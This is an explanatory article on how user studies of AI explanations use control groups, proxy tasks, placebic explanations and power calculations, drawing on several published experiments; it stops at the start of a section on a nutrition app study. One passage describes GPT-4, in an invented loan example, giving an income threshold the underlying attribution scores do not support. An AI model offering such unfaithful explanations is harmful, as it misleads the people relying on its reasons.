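# Control groups and proxy tasks in user studies of AI explanations

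## How studies test AI explanations on people

Explainable AI is machine learning research that tries to give people usable reasons for what an AI system does. An explanation here means information shown to a person about why the system gave a particular output, such as the words that led a filter to mark an email as spam, or a written reason for a diagnosis. Part of the demand for explanations is legal. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) point out in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* that US law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, and European law gives people limited rights to information about the logic of significant automated decisions.

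Researchers run user studies to test whether AI explanations help people. They show an AI system's outputs to participants, with explanations for some and without for others, and measure what the participants then understand, decide or believe. Each condition in the comparison is called an arm of the study. The results depend heavily on both what the comparison arm sees and what participants have to do. Working doctors and loan officers are hard to recruit, so researchers often use a proxy task instead, a simplified task that stands in for the work the explanation should support.

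### One loan refusal, explained four ways

Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability in Context*, invent a loan applicant with a credit score of 580 and an income of $28,000, whom a model turns down. They then explain the refusal in several formats. (The formats belong to two different imagined models, so they illustrate the types and do not compete on equal terms.)

The first format is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The example uses SHAP, a common method that takes the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output, and divides it among the applicant's features. The credit score receives −0.35, the income −0.25, an existing debt of $10,000 −0.15, and the length of employment +0.10. The scores sum to −0.65, so the length of employment offsets only a small part of the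 negative scores. For an image, the scores usually appear as a heat map over the pixels, called a saliency map.

An explanation by similar example shows the applicant, who has been in work for six years, a typical refused case: credit score 550, income $25,000, five years in work. It includes no importance scores, so the applicant can see the resemblance but has to guess which part of it mattered.

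A counterfactual describes a changed input for which the model would have given a different output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed using counterfactuals to help people understand an automated decision, contest it or get a better one next time. The invented applicant learns that someone with a score of 600, an income of $40,000 and only two years in work would have got the loan. One refusal can have many counterfactuals. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) lists several for a single refusal in real data from the lending platform Lending Club. According to one, the requested amount, which was $16,122 above the average, was too large given the rest of the application. The SHAP scores for the same loan did not let the applicant work out what would have to change.

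Prose from a language model is the newest of the four formats. Bello and colleagues had GPT-4 turn the SHAP scores into a few sentences that name the credit score as the most influential factor and then cover the others. When the imagined applicant asks about a higher income, GPT-4 replies that at around $50,000 the income might stop counting against the application. The SHAP scores don't support that figure, and GPT-4 offers in the same reply to run a simulation, which implies that nobody had run one. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) distinguishes between two uses of a language model, restating an attribution that another method has computed and inferring the important features without one. A reader may be unable to tell which of the two produced an explanation. The difference matters for faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects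 what drove the output of the model being explained.

Each of the four formats explains a single decision. In *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Ma (2024) distinguishes such local explanations from global ones, which describe the whole model, e.g., through its overall accuracy or the features that matter most across all applicants.

### Three levels of evaluation

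Most discussions of how to test explanations start from a three-level scheme that Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. The levels differ in who takes part and what they do.

*Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people. Researchers compute a formal property, such as how few features the explanation contains or whether removing the credit score changes the loan model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this mainly where earlier experiments with people have shown that the property matters. They also allow it for immature methods and when a human experiment would be unethical.

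In *human-grounded* evaluation, lay people do simplified tasks. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict what the model will output for a given input (forward simulation), or say what would have to change to get a different output. These studies cost less and can draw on a much larger pool of participants.

In *application-grounded* evaluation, real users do their real task, or at least part of it. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, and a tool that gives homework hints is judged by the students' later test scores. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding comparison with how well people do when given explanations written by other people.

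The term "proxy tasks" has two meanings. Doshi-Velez and Kim use it for the level of evaluation that involves no people. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 papers with user studies, uses it for the simplified tasks that participants perform, which is now a familiar usage.

The middle level depends on the assumption that whatever helps lay people with the simplified task will also help the real user with the real one. Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 list of open problems included which features of the real task a simplified version must keep. Rong and colleagues later found that the link between proxy tasks and real applications was still poorly understood.

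Few papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) collected 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the Scopus database. Only 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested human evaluation. The team read those, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 had tested anything on people, or 0.7% of the whole collection.

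That figure is almost certainly too low. The search looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" but not "user study", so a paper whose abstract used only that last phrase counted as untested. Nobody read the other 18,001 papers to check. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%.

Counts from major conferences are higher. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer fixed yes-or-no questions about 617 explainability papers from the machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Eleven percent claimed a user study, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness. At two 2025 conferences on computer vision and language processing, the share with user studies was between 19% and 20%. The language model agreed with the researchers' reading in 88% of 25 spot checks. The count leaves out conferences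 on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. An older review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta and colleagues, 2022), covered some 300 papers. A third of them offered only anecdotal evidence, and about one in five involved users. For the leading technical conferences, between a tenth and a fifth is therefore a better guess than 0.7%.

These counts include human studies of any quality. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many either asked participants only whether they found the output explainable, or compared the new method with an explanation containing grammatical errors or faulty logic, which almost any method would beat.

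### What the studies measure

Rong and colleagues sort the outcomes in their 97 papers into trust, understanding, usability and the joint performance of person and AI.

Researchers measure trust by questionnaire or by behaviour. The usual behavioural measure is how often participants go along with the AI. Researchers need to calculate this separately for correct and incorrect outputs, because frequent agreement is desirable when the AI is right but is overreliance when it is wrong. A rise in trust is therefore not necessarily an improvement. People may also say they trust a system and then ignore its advice, so Rong and colleagues recommend using both questionnaires and behavioural measures.

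Understanding can also be subjective or objective. Subjective understanding is what participants report ("I understand how the AI decides"). Objective understanding is how well they do on a task that requires it, such as predicting the model's output or identifying which features it uses. The two often differ. In one experiment that the survey describes, participants rated their own understanding lower after Chromik and colleagues asked them to apply what they thought they had learned from the explanations.

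Usability includes workload, satisfaction, ease of use and helpfulness. Rong and colleagues also count the detection of unwanted behaviour as usability, such as when participants notice that a model relies on a feature it should not use. Joint performance, the most practical outcome, is the share of correct decisions that people make with the AI's help, or the time they need.

Whether a study finds that explanations help depends partly on which outcome it measures. Across the surveyed papers, explanations fairly reliably improved subjective understanding. Results for objective understanding and joint performance were mixed, and only about half of the studies that compared explanations with none, or with placebo explanations, found a gain in trust. A study that only asks people whether they understand therefore uses the measure on which explanations tend to do best. The same concern now applies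 to narrative explanations written by language models, which the subtitle of *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) classes as trust heuristics rather than decision aids.

### Who sees which explanation

Each participant sees only one arm of a study in a between-subjects design and all of them in a within-subjects design. Slightly more than 55% of the studies that Rong and colleagues reviewed were between-subjects, about 30% were within-subjects, and the rest mixed the two.

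A between-subjects study depends on random assignment. If participants chose their own arm, curious or technically minded people might be more likely to choose the explanations, and a better score in that arm would be weak evidence that the explanations helped. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, though only with enough people. Within-subjects studies need fewer participants because each person is compared with themselves, which is useful when participants are hard to recruit, as radiologists are. However, people carry over what they have learned. Someone who has just studied ten loan refusals with explanations will apply what they learned to an eleventh without one. Researchers randomise the order of the arms so that this effect does not favour any one of them, but participants still remember what they saw.

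In 2018, Binns and colleagues used both between-subjects and within-subjects designs to test whether the style of an explanation changes how just an automated decision seems. They wrote fictional cases, such as a refused loan or an expensive car insurance premium, and four styles of explanation: the influence of each input, the change that would have reversed the decision, a similar past case, and statistics about the person's demographic group. In the between-subjects study, they randomly assigned 325 people to five arms of 65. Four arms each saw a single style throughout, and the fifth saw the decisions without explanations. Everyone rated statements such as whether the process was fair and whether the person deserved the outcome. In the within-subjects study, 65 people saw four lenders or insurers turn down the same applicant, each with a different style of explanation, in random order.

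The designs produced different results. Explanation style mattered mainly to people who could compare several styles side by side. Among people who saw only one style, differences between the scenarios obscured any effect of the explanation. Later experiments have not settled the question. Rong and colleagues report one in which attribution scores and counterfactuals made decisions seem fairer, while highlighting the important features without scores did not. They conclude overall that explanations do little to convince people that a model is fair. The between-subjects result is arguably more relevant to real applicants, who normally get one letter from one lender.

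Many studies are small. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 user studies and found sample sizes from 3 to 680 people, with a mean of 95. Of these studies, 81 had fewer than 100 people. A study with 95 people split evenly across five groups would have 19 in each.

### A checklist from 97 user studies

Rong and colleagues end their survey with guidelines for planning, running and reporting a study. Much of this is general good practice, such as registering the hypotheses in advance and checking that participants pay attention. Five of the guidelines concern the control group and the proxy task, and they justify these very briefly.

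| What Rong and colleagues ask for | The reason they give |
|---|---|
| A baseline without explanations | A contest between explanations always has a winner, whether or not any of them helps |
| A baseline such as random explanations, if the study compares explanations with one another | None, beyond references to three papers |
| A task of carefully balanced difficulty | Critics have called forward simulation unrealistically complex for image models |
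| A task close to the intended application | Even slight differences between tasks may void the findings; they cite one experiment |
| Participants with some background knowledge of the task, but not too much | Too much could bias judgement or performance; they cite no study |

A random explanation has the usual format, but chance supplies its content, so it has nothing to do with how the model works.

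The survey is understandably brief because it summarizes other people's practice. Its list therefore records what experienced researchers recommend, and evidence for each item has to come from experiments that varied the control or the task and compared the results.

The last item can also conflict with the same survey's advice that participants should have the same background as the eventual users. The two agree when those users are bank customers, and Rong and colleagues warn against testing loan explanations only on computer science students, who may already know how such explanations work. But they conflict when a tool is built for specialists, who know a great deal. Readers can't easily check whether past studies followed the advice, because only 34 of the 121 studies in the 2025 review reported what participants knew about AI, and only 57 reported what they knew about the subject matter.

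The baseline without explanations has the clearest argument for it, as the experiments of Binns and colleagues show. Their within-subjects study, the one in which explanation style made a difference, compared four styles but included no decision without an explanation. It could therefore show that people judged some explanations more favourably than others, but not that any of the four was better than no explanation.

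## The group that sees no explanation

A baseline group that sees no explanations may or may not see the AI's output. If it doesn't, researchers can credit an explanation with a benefit that came from the output.

### Three arms and what their differences measure

In a no-AI arm, participants do the task alone. A loan officer, for instance, decides after reading only the application. In a no-explanation arm, the officer also sees the AI's output, such as a prediction that the applicant will default. In the explanation arm, the officer also sees an explanation of that output. If researchers assign people to the arms at random and use the same cases throughout, each arm differs from the one before by a single addition.

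Suppose that officers decide 60% of cases correctly alone, 70% with the AI's output, and 71% with the output and an explanation.

| Comparison | Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Output only, minus no AI | 10 points | The effect of showing the output |
| Output and explanation, minus output only | 1 point | The effect of adding the explanation |
| Output and explanation, minus no AI | 11 points | Both effects together |

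Researchers who run only the no-AI arm and the explanation arm can measure the 11-point gain, but they can't tell how much of it came from the AI's output and how much from the explanation. The output could have added nothing and the explanation 11 points, or the output could have added 15 points and the explanation taken away 4. Leaving out the arm that sees the output without an explanation tends to make explanations look more helpful than they are, because people who are less accurate than an AI can gain a lot simply by copying its output.

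The 1-point difference applies to an explanation that people see alongside the output. Testing whether an explanation also helps people who never see the output would take a fourth arm. Hiding the output from that arm is hard, because a list of reasons for refusing a loan also reveals the refusal.

### A missing arm in the operating theatre

In *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (2017 preprint; journal version 2018), Lundberg, Nair and colleagues tested Prescience, a model that predicts whether a patient's blood oxygen will fall dangerously low. Prescience displays a risk, such as odds 2.4 times the normal level, and a feature attribution that might list a high body mass index and shallow breaths as the main reasons.

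Five practising anaesthesiologists watched replays of recorded operations and estimated the risk. They made 198 estimates for the start of an operation and 523 for the next five minutes of one. Each doctor used Prescience on about half of the cases and worked without it on the rest, so nobody judged the same case twice.

Lundberg and colleagues scored the estimates by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that a doctor assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case in which oxygen fell than to one in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

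| | Doctors alone | Doctors with risk and explanation | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The doctors clearly did better with Prescience. But no group saw the risk without the reasons, so the gains of 0.16 and 0.12 reflect the combined effect of the risk figure and the explanation. The explanation may have contributed little, since the last column shows that a doctor who ignored it and copied the risk figure every time would have beaten the average aided doctor. Lundberg and colleagues observe that when doctors departed from Prescience's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The explanations may have persuaded doctors to take the figure seriously, or given them grounds for overruling it when they should not have, and the data fit both accounts.

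The package is arguably the right thing to test for a hospital deciding whether to install the whole system. The explanations were also meant to help doctors choose a remedy, such as correcting shallow breathing, but this task did not measure that. However, the abstract says that performance improved when Prescience supplied interpretable risks with contributing factors, and a reader could easily take that as evidence for the explanations.

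### An experiment with all three arms

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) ran the full design. They recruited 300 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and put 50 in each of six groups (three arms on each of two datasets). In one dataset, participants judged from a short profile whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, they judged whether someone in census data had a high or low income.

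Each participant made 50 judgements after 10 practice rounds and learned after each judgement whether it was correct. Both answers were right equally often, so guessing would score 50%. The AI's accuracy was about 69% on reoffending and 84% on income. The explanations were "anchors", short if-then rules that name a few features that are enough to determine the model's prediction, largely regardless of the other features.

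On the income task, people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than people without AI (p < 0.01), as were people who saw both the prediction and the explanation (p < 0.001). Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the arms did not really differ. The two AI arms did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, no two arms differed significantly. Participants without AI were already right 63.7% of the time on that task, so they had little to gain by copying an AI that was right 69% of the time.

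Without the prediction-only arm, the income result would have looked like strong evidence for explanations, with a p-value below 0.001. Alufaisan and colleagues point this out and call that conclusion reasonable but flawed. The direct comparison between the two AI arms tests whether the explanation added anything, and it showed no reliable difference. The explanation arm did beat the no-AI arm with a smaller p-value than the prediction-only arm did, but that gap in p-values doesn't show that the explanation helped.

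The other results were similar. Explanations did not make people follow the AI more often or feel more confident. People in both AI arms were somewhat better than chance at spotting the AI's mistakes, again with no significant difference between the arms. Only 14 of the 200 people with AI support were more accurate than the AI on the 50 cases they were given. Ten of them had seen only predictions, and four had also seen explanations. The researchers had predicted the reverse, but the numbers are too small to conclude much.

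*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) studied explanations written by language models. Of the 80 people who saw only the AI's predictions, 24 were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people who also read a neutral explanation, and lower among those who read either of two explanations designed to persuade.

### Why a contest always has a winner

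Many studies compare explanation methods with each other and leave out the no-explanation arm altogether. The objection in the checklist by Rong and colleagues, that such a contest always has a winner, rests on three premises:

1. A contest gives each method an average score, and averages almost never tie exactly. Even if all the methods were equally useless, chance would put one of them on top.

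2. The ranking depends only on the differences between the methods. Adding the same amount to every score, or subtracting it, leaves the ranking unchanged.

3. Whether a method helps depends on how its score compares with the score that people reach with the AI's output alone, which a contest does not measure.

The method that ranks first may therefore help people a lot, a little or not at all, or even make them do worse. For example, three methods might score 66%, 69% and 71%. All three help if people who see only the output score 64%, but if those people score 74%, even the best method lowers scores by three points.

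Careful researchers declare a winner only if the difference is statistically significant, and equally useless methods usually won't produce such a difference. This weakens the first premise only somewhat. Four methods make six pairs, and if researchers test each pair at the usual 5% level without a correction, they will find at least one false difference about one time in five. More importantly, testing for significance doesn't address the other two premises, because a method can be significantly better than its rivals and still be worse than no explanation.

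A study that only compares kinds of explanation with each other is useful when showing no explanation is not an option. For example, a lender that must by law give reasons for a refusal needs to know which kind of reason serves applicants best. But the lender can't conclude from such a study that the best kind is better than giving no reason.

### Three explanations of house prices

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, provide a good test of this argument, because they ran a contest and included a no-explanation arm. They asked 236 people to estimate the prices of Dutch houses with the help of an AI's prediction. One arm saw the prediction alone. The second also saw SHAP scores, and the third a counterfactual with a single value for each feature, e.g., a living area at which the model would have predicted €50,000 less. The fourth saw an interval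 counterfactual, which gives a range of values for each feature instead of a single one. (The abstract calls the design within-subjects, but the methods section describes random assignment of each person to one arm.)

In the first block, participants saw 20 houses with the AI's prediction for each. Everyone except the control group also saw an explanation. The table compares the errors of participants who saw an explanation with those of the control group. The differences are in standardised units, and a negative number means smaller errors with an explanation.

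| Explanation | Change in error against no explanation | p |
|---|---|---|
| Interval counterfactual | −0.164 | below 0.05 |
| Single-value counterfactual | −0.123 | 0.079 |
| SHAP scores | −0.097 | 0.163 |

Only the interval counterfactuals significantly beat no explanation, and the three types of explanation did not differ significantly from each other. Without a control group, Röber and colleagues would have found intervals ranked first in a statistical tie, and they could not have told whether any of the tied methods were useful. The comparison with no explanation gave evidence that at least one of them helped.

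However, the control arm does not support every conclusion the paper draws from it. According to the abstract, the results clearly show that interval explanations are superior to the other types. This wrongly infers a significant difference between explanation types from the fact that one differed significantly from the control and another did not. The gap between the two kinds of counterfactual is 0.041, a quarter of the gap between intervals and no explanation, and the direct comparison did not confirm it.

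The evidence that intervals beat no explanation is also fairly weak. The p-values of the other two arms imply a standard error of about 0.07, so the interval result would have roughly p = 0.02. With three explanations tested against one control, a Bonferroni correction (which divides the 5% limit by the number of tests) would require p below about 0.017. A gain over no explanation could also come from having something extra to read, so some researchers add a placebic explanation as a further control.

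In a later block, participants saw 20 new houses without help and estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction. The arms did not differ significantly on either estimate. In the last block, participants chose for each of 30 houses whether to let the AI make the estimate. People who had seen intervals chose the AI more often than the control group did when all ten features of the house were visible, but all the arms relied on it about equally when the researchers hid three features.

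There was no no-AI arm, which does no harm here, because the question was what explanations add to a prediction.

### When the answer already contains reasons

Researchers can show a house-price model's prediction with or without an explanation. But a language model that recommends refusing a loan may mix the recommendation and the reasons in one paragraph, so researchers have to decide what to show the group that sees no explanation.

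The control group can see only the model's recommendation, with all the reasons removed. The difference between the groups is then the effect of everything the model offers in support of its answer. Alternatively, the control group can see the model's ordinary reply, including its reasons, while the other group sees the same reply plus an additional explanation. This comparison measures only the effect of the addition, so calling the control "no explanation" would be misleading. Someone who reads that explanations made no difference might conclude that the reasons in the original reply were useless, even though both groups saw them.

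Researchers also have to show both groups the same AI answers. If they instruct the model to answer without giving reasons for one group, it may reach different answers, and the groups will then differ in how often the AI is right. It is safer to generate each answer once, with its reasons, and hide the reasons from one group.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed their control group an AI's answers without explanations. They had the language model DeepSeek R1 solve mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an argument but mostly not enough to check the result. Each person saw eight problems with the AI's answers, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. Each correct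 judgement earned $0.25.

The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. The first group saw only the problem and the answer. The second also saw R1's reasoning trace, the long text that the model writes before it answers. The third saw a summary of that trace instead. The fourth read an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards. The fifth read arguments for and against the answer.

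| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgements correct | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

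False trust here means the share of accepted answers that were wrong. A no-AI arm would make no sense in this experiment, because participants would have no AI answer to judge. Guessing gives 50% correct judgements, and people who saw only the AI's answer did barely better.

In Palod and colleagues' results, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer, and all four kinds of explanation lowered it. This contradicts their statement that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust over the baseline and that only two-sided arguments reduced it. In a footnote, they acknowledge the high baseline and attribute it to the participants' limited knowledge of the subject.

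The acceptance rates are more informative than the false-trust figures because they separate helpful agreement from overreliance. Compared with showing the answer alone, reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong ones by about 4. Two-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by 7 points and cut acceptance of wrong ones by 7. So the paper's concern that explanations persuade people regardless of correctness fits the one-sided arguments better than the traces.

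Most of these differences could be chance. Participants in each arm judged about 100 wrong answers in total, so a difference between two arms has a standard error of about 7 points. The 7-point drop in overreliance with two-sided arguments is one standard error. The 15-point rise with reasoning traces is a little over two standard errors, without accounting for each person having given several answers.

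The bare answer is also an artificial baseline for some purposes. Commercial reasoning models usually display a summary of their reasoning, so a company considering a change to the display would want to compare the alternatives with that summary. Compared with the summary, full traces raise acceptance of right answers by 9 points but also raise acceptance of wrong ones by 3, so they look slightly worse than they do against the bare answer. Two-sided arguments still improve on the summary, but only by 2 points for right answers and 4 for wrong ones.

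The value of an explanation also seems to depend on whether people can check the answer themselves. On problems that participants said they could not solve, the group that saw only the answer judged 46.7% correctly, and the group that saw the reasoning trace judged 58.9% correctly. On problems that participants said they knew how to solve, the answer-only group did better, at 80.0% compared with 63.6%. These subgroups are small, but people who know the answer plausibly have little use for someone else's reasoning.

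### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose that people with the AI's output alone decide 68% of cases correctly, and researchers hope that an explanation will raise this to 74%. How many answers do they need? By convention they accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that does not exist, and they want 80% power, i.e., an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it does exist. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of answers per arm:

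n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.68 × 0.32 + 0.74 × 0.26) / 0.06² ≈ 890

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much right-or-wrong answers vary by chance, and the 0.06 is the hoped-for gain. Because the formula squares the gain, halving it to 3 points would roughly quadruple the number of answers needed.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent. If each participant judges 24 cases, it might seem that 38 people per arm would be enough, since 38 × 24 is 912. But some people are better at the task than others, so 24 answers from one person carry less information than single answers from 24 people. The intraclass correlation measures this. It is the share of the variation in answers that comes from stable differences between people. With a correlation of 0.05, the required number of answers grows by a factor known as the design effect:

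1 + (24 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.15

The researchers then need about 1,920 answers per arm, or 80 people. With only 38 people per arm, they would have about a 50% chance of detecting the 6-point gain.

Asking each person for more answers helps only up to a point. At a correlation of 0.05, this study needs at least 45 people per arm, however many cases each person judges. This is a problem for studies of specialists such as fraud analysts, who are rarely available in such numbers. These studies typically collect many answers from a few people.

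The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and the required sample size is sensitive to it. At 0.10, the study would need 123 people per arm. The reoffending experiment allows a rough check. In its no-AI arm, people's scores had a standard deviation of 9.24 points. If everyone had been equally good and had given 50 independent answers, it would have been about 6.8. The excess implies a correlation of about 0.017, at which 52 people per arm would be enough. The correlation could easily be higher in tasks where prior knowledge matters more than it does in guessing whether strangers will reoffend. The calculation also ignores differences between cases. An explanation may help with some cases and not others, so researchers who reuse a handful of cases learn little about the rest, however many people they recruit.

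Many studies are too small by this standard. In the 2025 review of 121 studies, the mean was 95 participants, enough for one arm of the example and part of another. Rong and colleagues report that between-subjects studies average around 350 people without special expertise, enough for four arms of 80. They advise researchers to do a power calculation for their own design rather than copy a typical number.

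### What a non-significant result leaves open

Suppose the researchers recruit 80 people per arm and find 68% correct answers without the explanation and 70% with it. The difference is not significant (p is about 0.36), but that does not show that the explanation had no effect. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −2 to +6 points. It includes zero, a small harm, and the full gain that the researchers hoped for.

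The same caution applies to the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues. They write that a lack of statistical power does not explain why they found no meaningful effect, and they had planned for more than 80% power to detect a medium-sized one. With 50 people per arm and scores as spread out as in the group above, a medium effect is about 5 percentage points. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from explanations, but a gain of 2 or 3 points could easily have gone unnoticed on either dataset.

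To show that an explanation makes no practical difference, researchers have to decide in advance the smallest difference that would matter, say 3 points, and then show that the whole confidence interval lies between −3 and +3. This usually takes more participants than detecting a 6-point gain, which is one reason studies rarely establish that an explanation is useless.

### What happens when researchers pool the studies

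Studies that compare explanations with predictions alone disagree about whether explanations help. Alufaisan and colleagues discuss five earlier papers. Two found that explanations improved decisions, one on the fat content of meals and the other on fake hotel reviews. A third, on reoffending and loans, found no benefit. The other two, one on property prices and one on incomes, found some evidence that explanations made decisions worse. Alufaisan and colleagues suggest that explanations may help only where the material is highly intuitive.

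Reviews offer some support for this. Rong and colleagues found that explanations improved decisions most clearly when they highlighted features in text. Showing similar examples did not help with text classification. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explanations in AI-assisted decisions, describes a 2022 meta-analysis in which Schemmer and colleagues statistically combined the results of 44 studies from nine papers. They too found explanations more effective with text than with tables of data. This may be because a reader can judge whether a highlighted phrase in a review sounds fake, whereas a highlighted number in a table means little to someone who doesn't know how such numbers usually relate to the outcome.

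The largest meta-analyses use a different baseline. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 100 experiments and compared people working with AI against the better of the two alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations. Similarly, the anaesthesiologists did worse with Prescience than Prescience did alone, although they improved on their own unaided performance.

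The same team has since repeated its analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

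That last result has the flaw of the two-arm design on a larger scale, so it does not supply the missing evidence for explanations. To qualify, an experiment had to include people working alone, but it did not need an arm with the AI's output and no explanation. The analysis therefore compares the combined effect of output and explanation in some experiments with the effect of output alone in others, which also differed in their AIs, tasks and participants. If the AIs that gave explanations were also more accurate, the gains would be larger even if nobody read the explanations. This is a realistic worry, since the same analysis found larger gains where the AI alone outperformed people.

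Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory and do not claim that explanations caused the larger gains. A cleaner estimate would use only experiments that randomly assigned people to see the AI's output with or without an explanation, and would pool the differences within each experiment. For generative AI, researchers would also have to check what each control group saw, because a language model's ordinary reply may already contain reasons for its answer.

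## Empty explanations and the effect of being given one

Adding an explanation to an AI's output does more than inform people about the AI. It gives them more to read, so they may spend longer on each case. It also makes the screen look more carefully designed, and a system that gives reasons may seem more competent. Any of these effects could raise trust ratings or make participants decide more carefully, even if the explanation is worthless. Comparing the explanation with a no-explanation arm doesn't separate these effects from those of what people learned from it.

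Expectation alone can change how well people perform a task. *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes an experiment at Aalto University in which people did a simple letter-recognition task once on their own and once supposedly with an AI's help. They did better when they believed an AI was helping, even if the researchers had told them it was unreliable.

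### Presence and content

To separate these effects, researchers can add an arm that sees a placebic explanation, which is text or graphics that look like an explanation but tell the reader nothing new. An applicant might read that the bank refused the loan "because the algorithm calculated this result". With three arms, the total effect of a real explanation splits into two parts:

presence effect = placebic explanation − no explanation

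content effect = real explanation − placebic explanation

Suppose people rate their trust in a loan model at 3.4 out of 5 without an explanation, 3.8 with a placebic one and 3.9 with a real one. The presence effect is 0.4 and the content effect is 0.1. Without the placebic arm, the researchers would attribute the full gain of 0.5 to the content of their explanation, although a placebic explanation would have produced four fifths of it.

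Unlike patients given a dummy pill, readers can often tell when an explanation is empty, and it may annoy them. If it does, the placebic arm scores lower than the arm with no explanation, and the content effect comes out larger than the total effect. The presence effect therefore depends on the filler used, and different filler might produce a different effect.

### Cutting in at the photocopier

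The idea comes from social psychology. For *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), Langer, Blank and Chanowitz approached 120 people who were about to use a library photocopier at the City University of New York and asked to go first. Some heard only the request ("May I use the xerox machine?"). Others also heard a placebic reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the person asking had fewer pages to copy than the person at the machine, and large if they had more.

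| | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% agreed (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large favour | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

For small favours, the presence effect was 33 percentage points and the content effect 1 point. For large favours, the presence effect was zero and the content effect 18 points. Langer and colleagues had predicted this pattern. They argued that people follow a habitual script for trivial requests, agreeing if they are given any reason, and start to pay attention to the reason when agreeing would inconvenience them.

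The evidence from this famous experiment is thin, because the 33-point effect is a difference of five people. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculates that the effect has a standard error of 14 points, which puts it just over two standard errors from zero. Across small and large favours together, 37.5% of people agreed without a reason, 50% with the placebic reason and 62.5% with the real one, and the presence effect shrinks to 12.5 points with a standard error of 11. The data don't firmly establish that the size of the favour matters either, since the presence effects for small and large favours differ by 33 points with a standard error of 19. Gelman also objects to how later writers retell the result. A 2023 business book, for instance, reports that a meaningless reason persuades people as well as a good one, which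 was true only of the small favours.

The psychologist Valerie Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, repeated the photocopier experiment with new wordings. In her first study, of 82 people, fewer agreed when the reason was within the asker's control ("because I don't want to wait") than when it was not ("because I feel really sick"). In two further studies, of 42 and 96 people, controllable reasons also did worse than the original requests, and neither study reproduced the 1978 result. Folkes concluded that people do take in what they hear. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, and that nothing in the new data contradicted this. Folkes's studies are only a partial replication because she changed the wordings, but they suggest that a poor reason can make people less willing to agree.

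### A nutrition app with empty reasons

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to AI in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They describe their study as the first to test whether placebic explanations produce as much trust in an intelligent system as real ones. They chose a low-risk setting to match the small favours at the photocopier.

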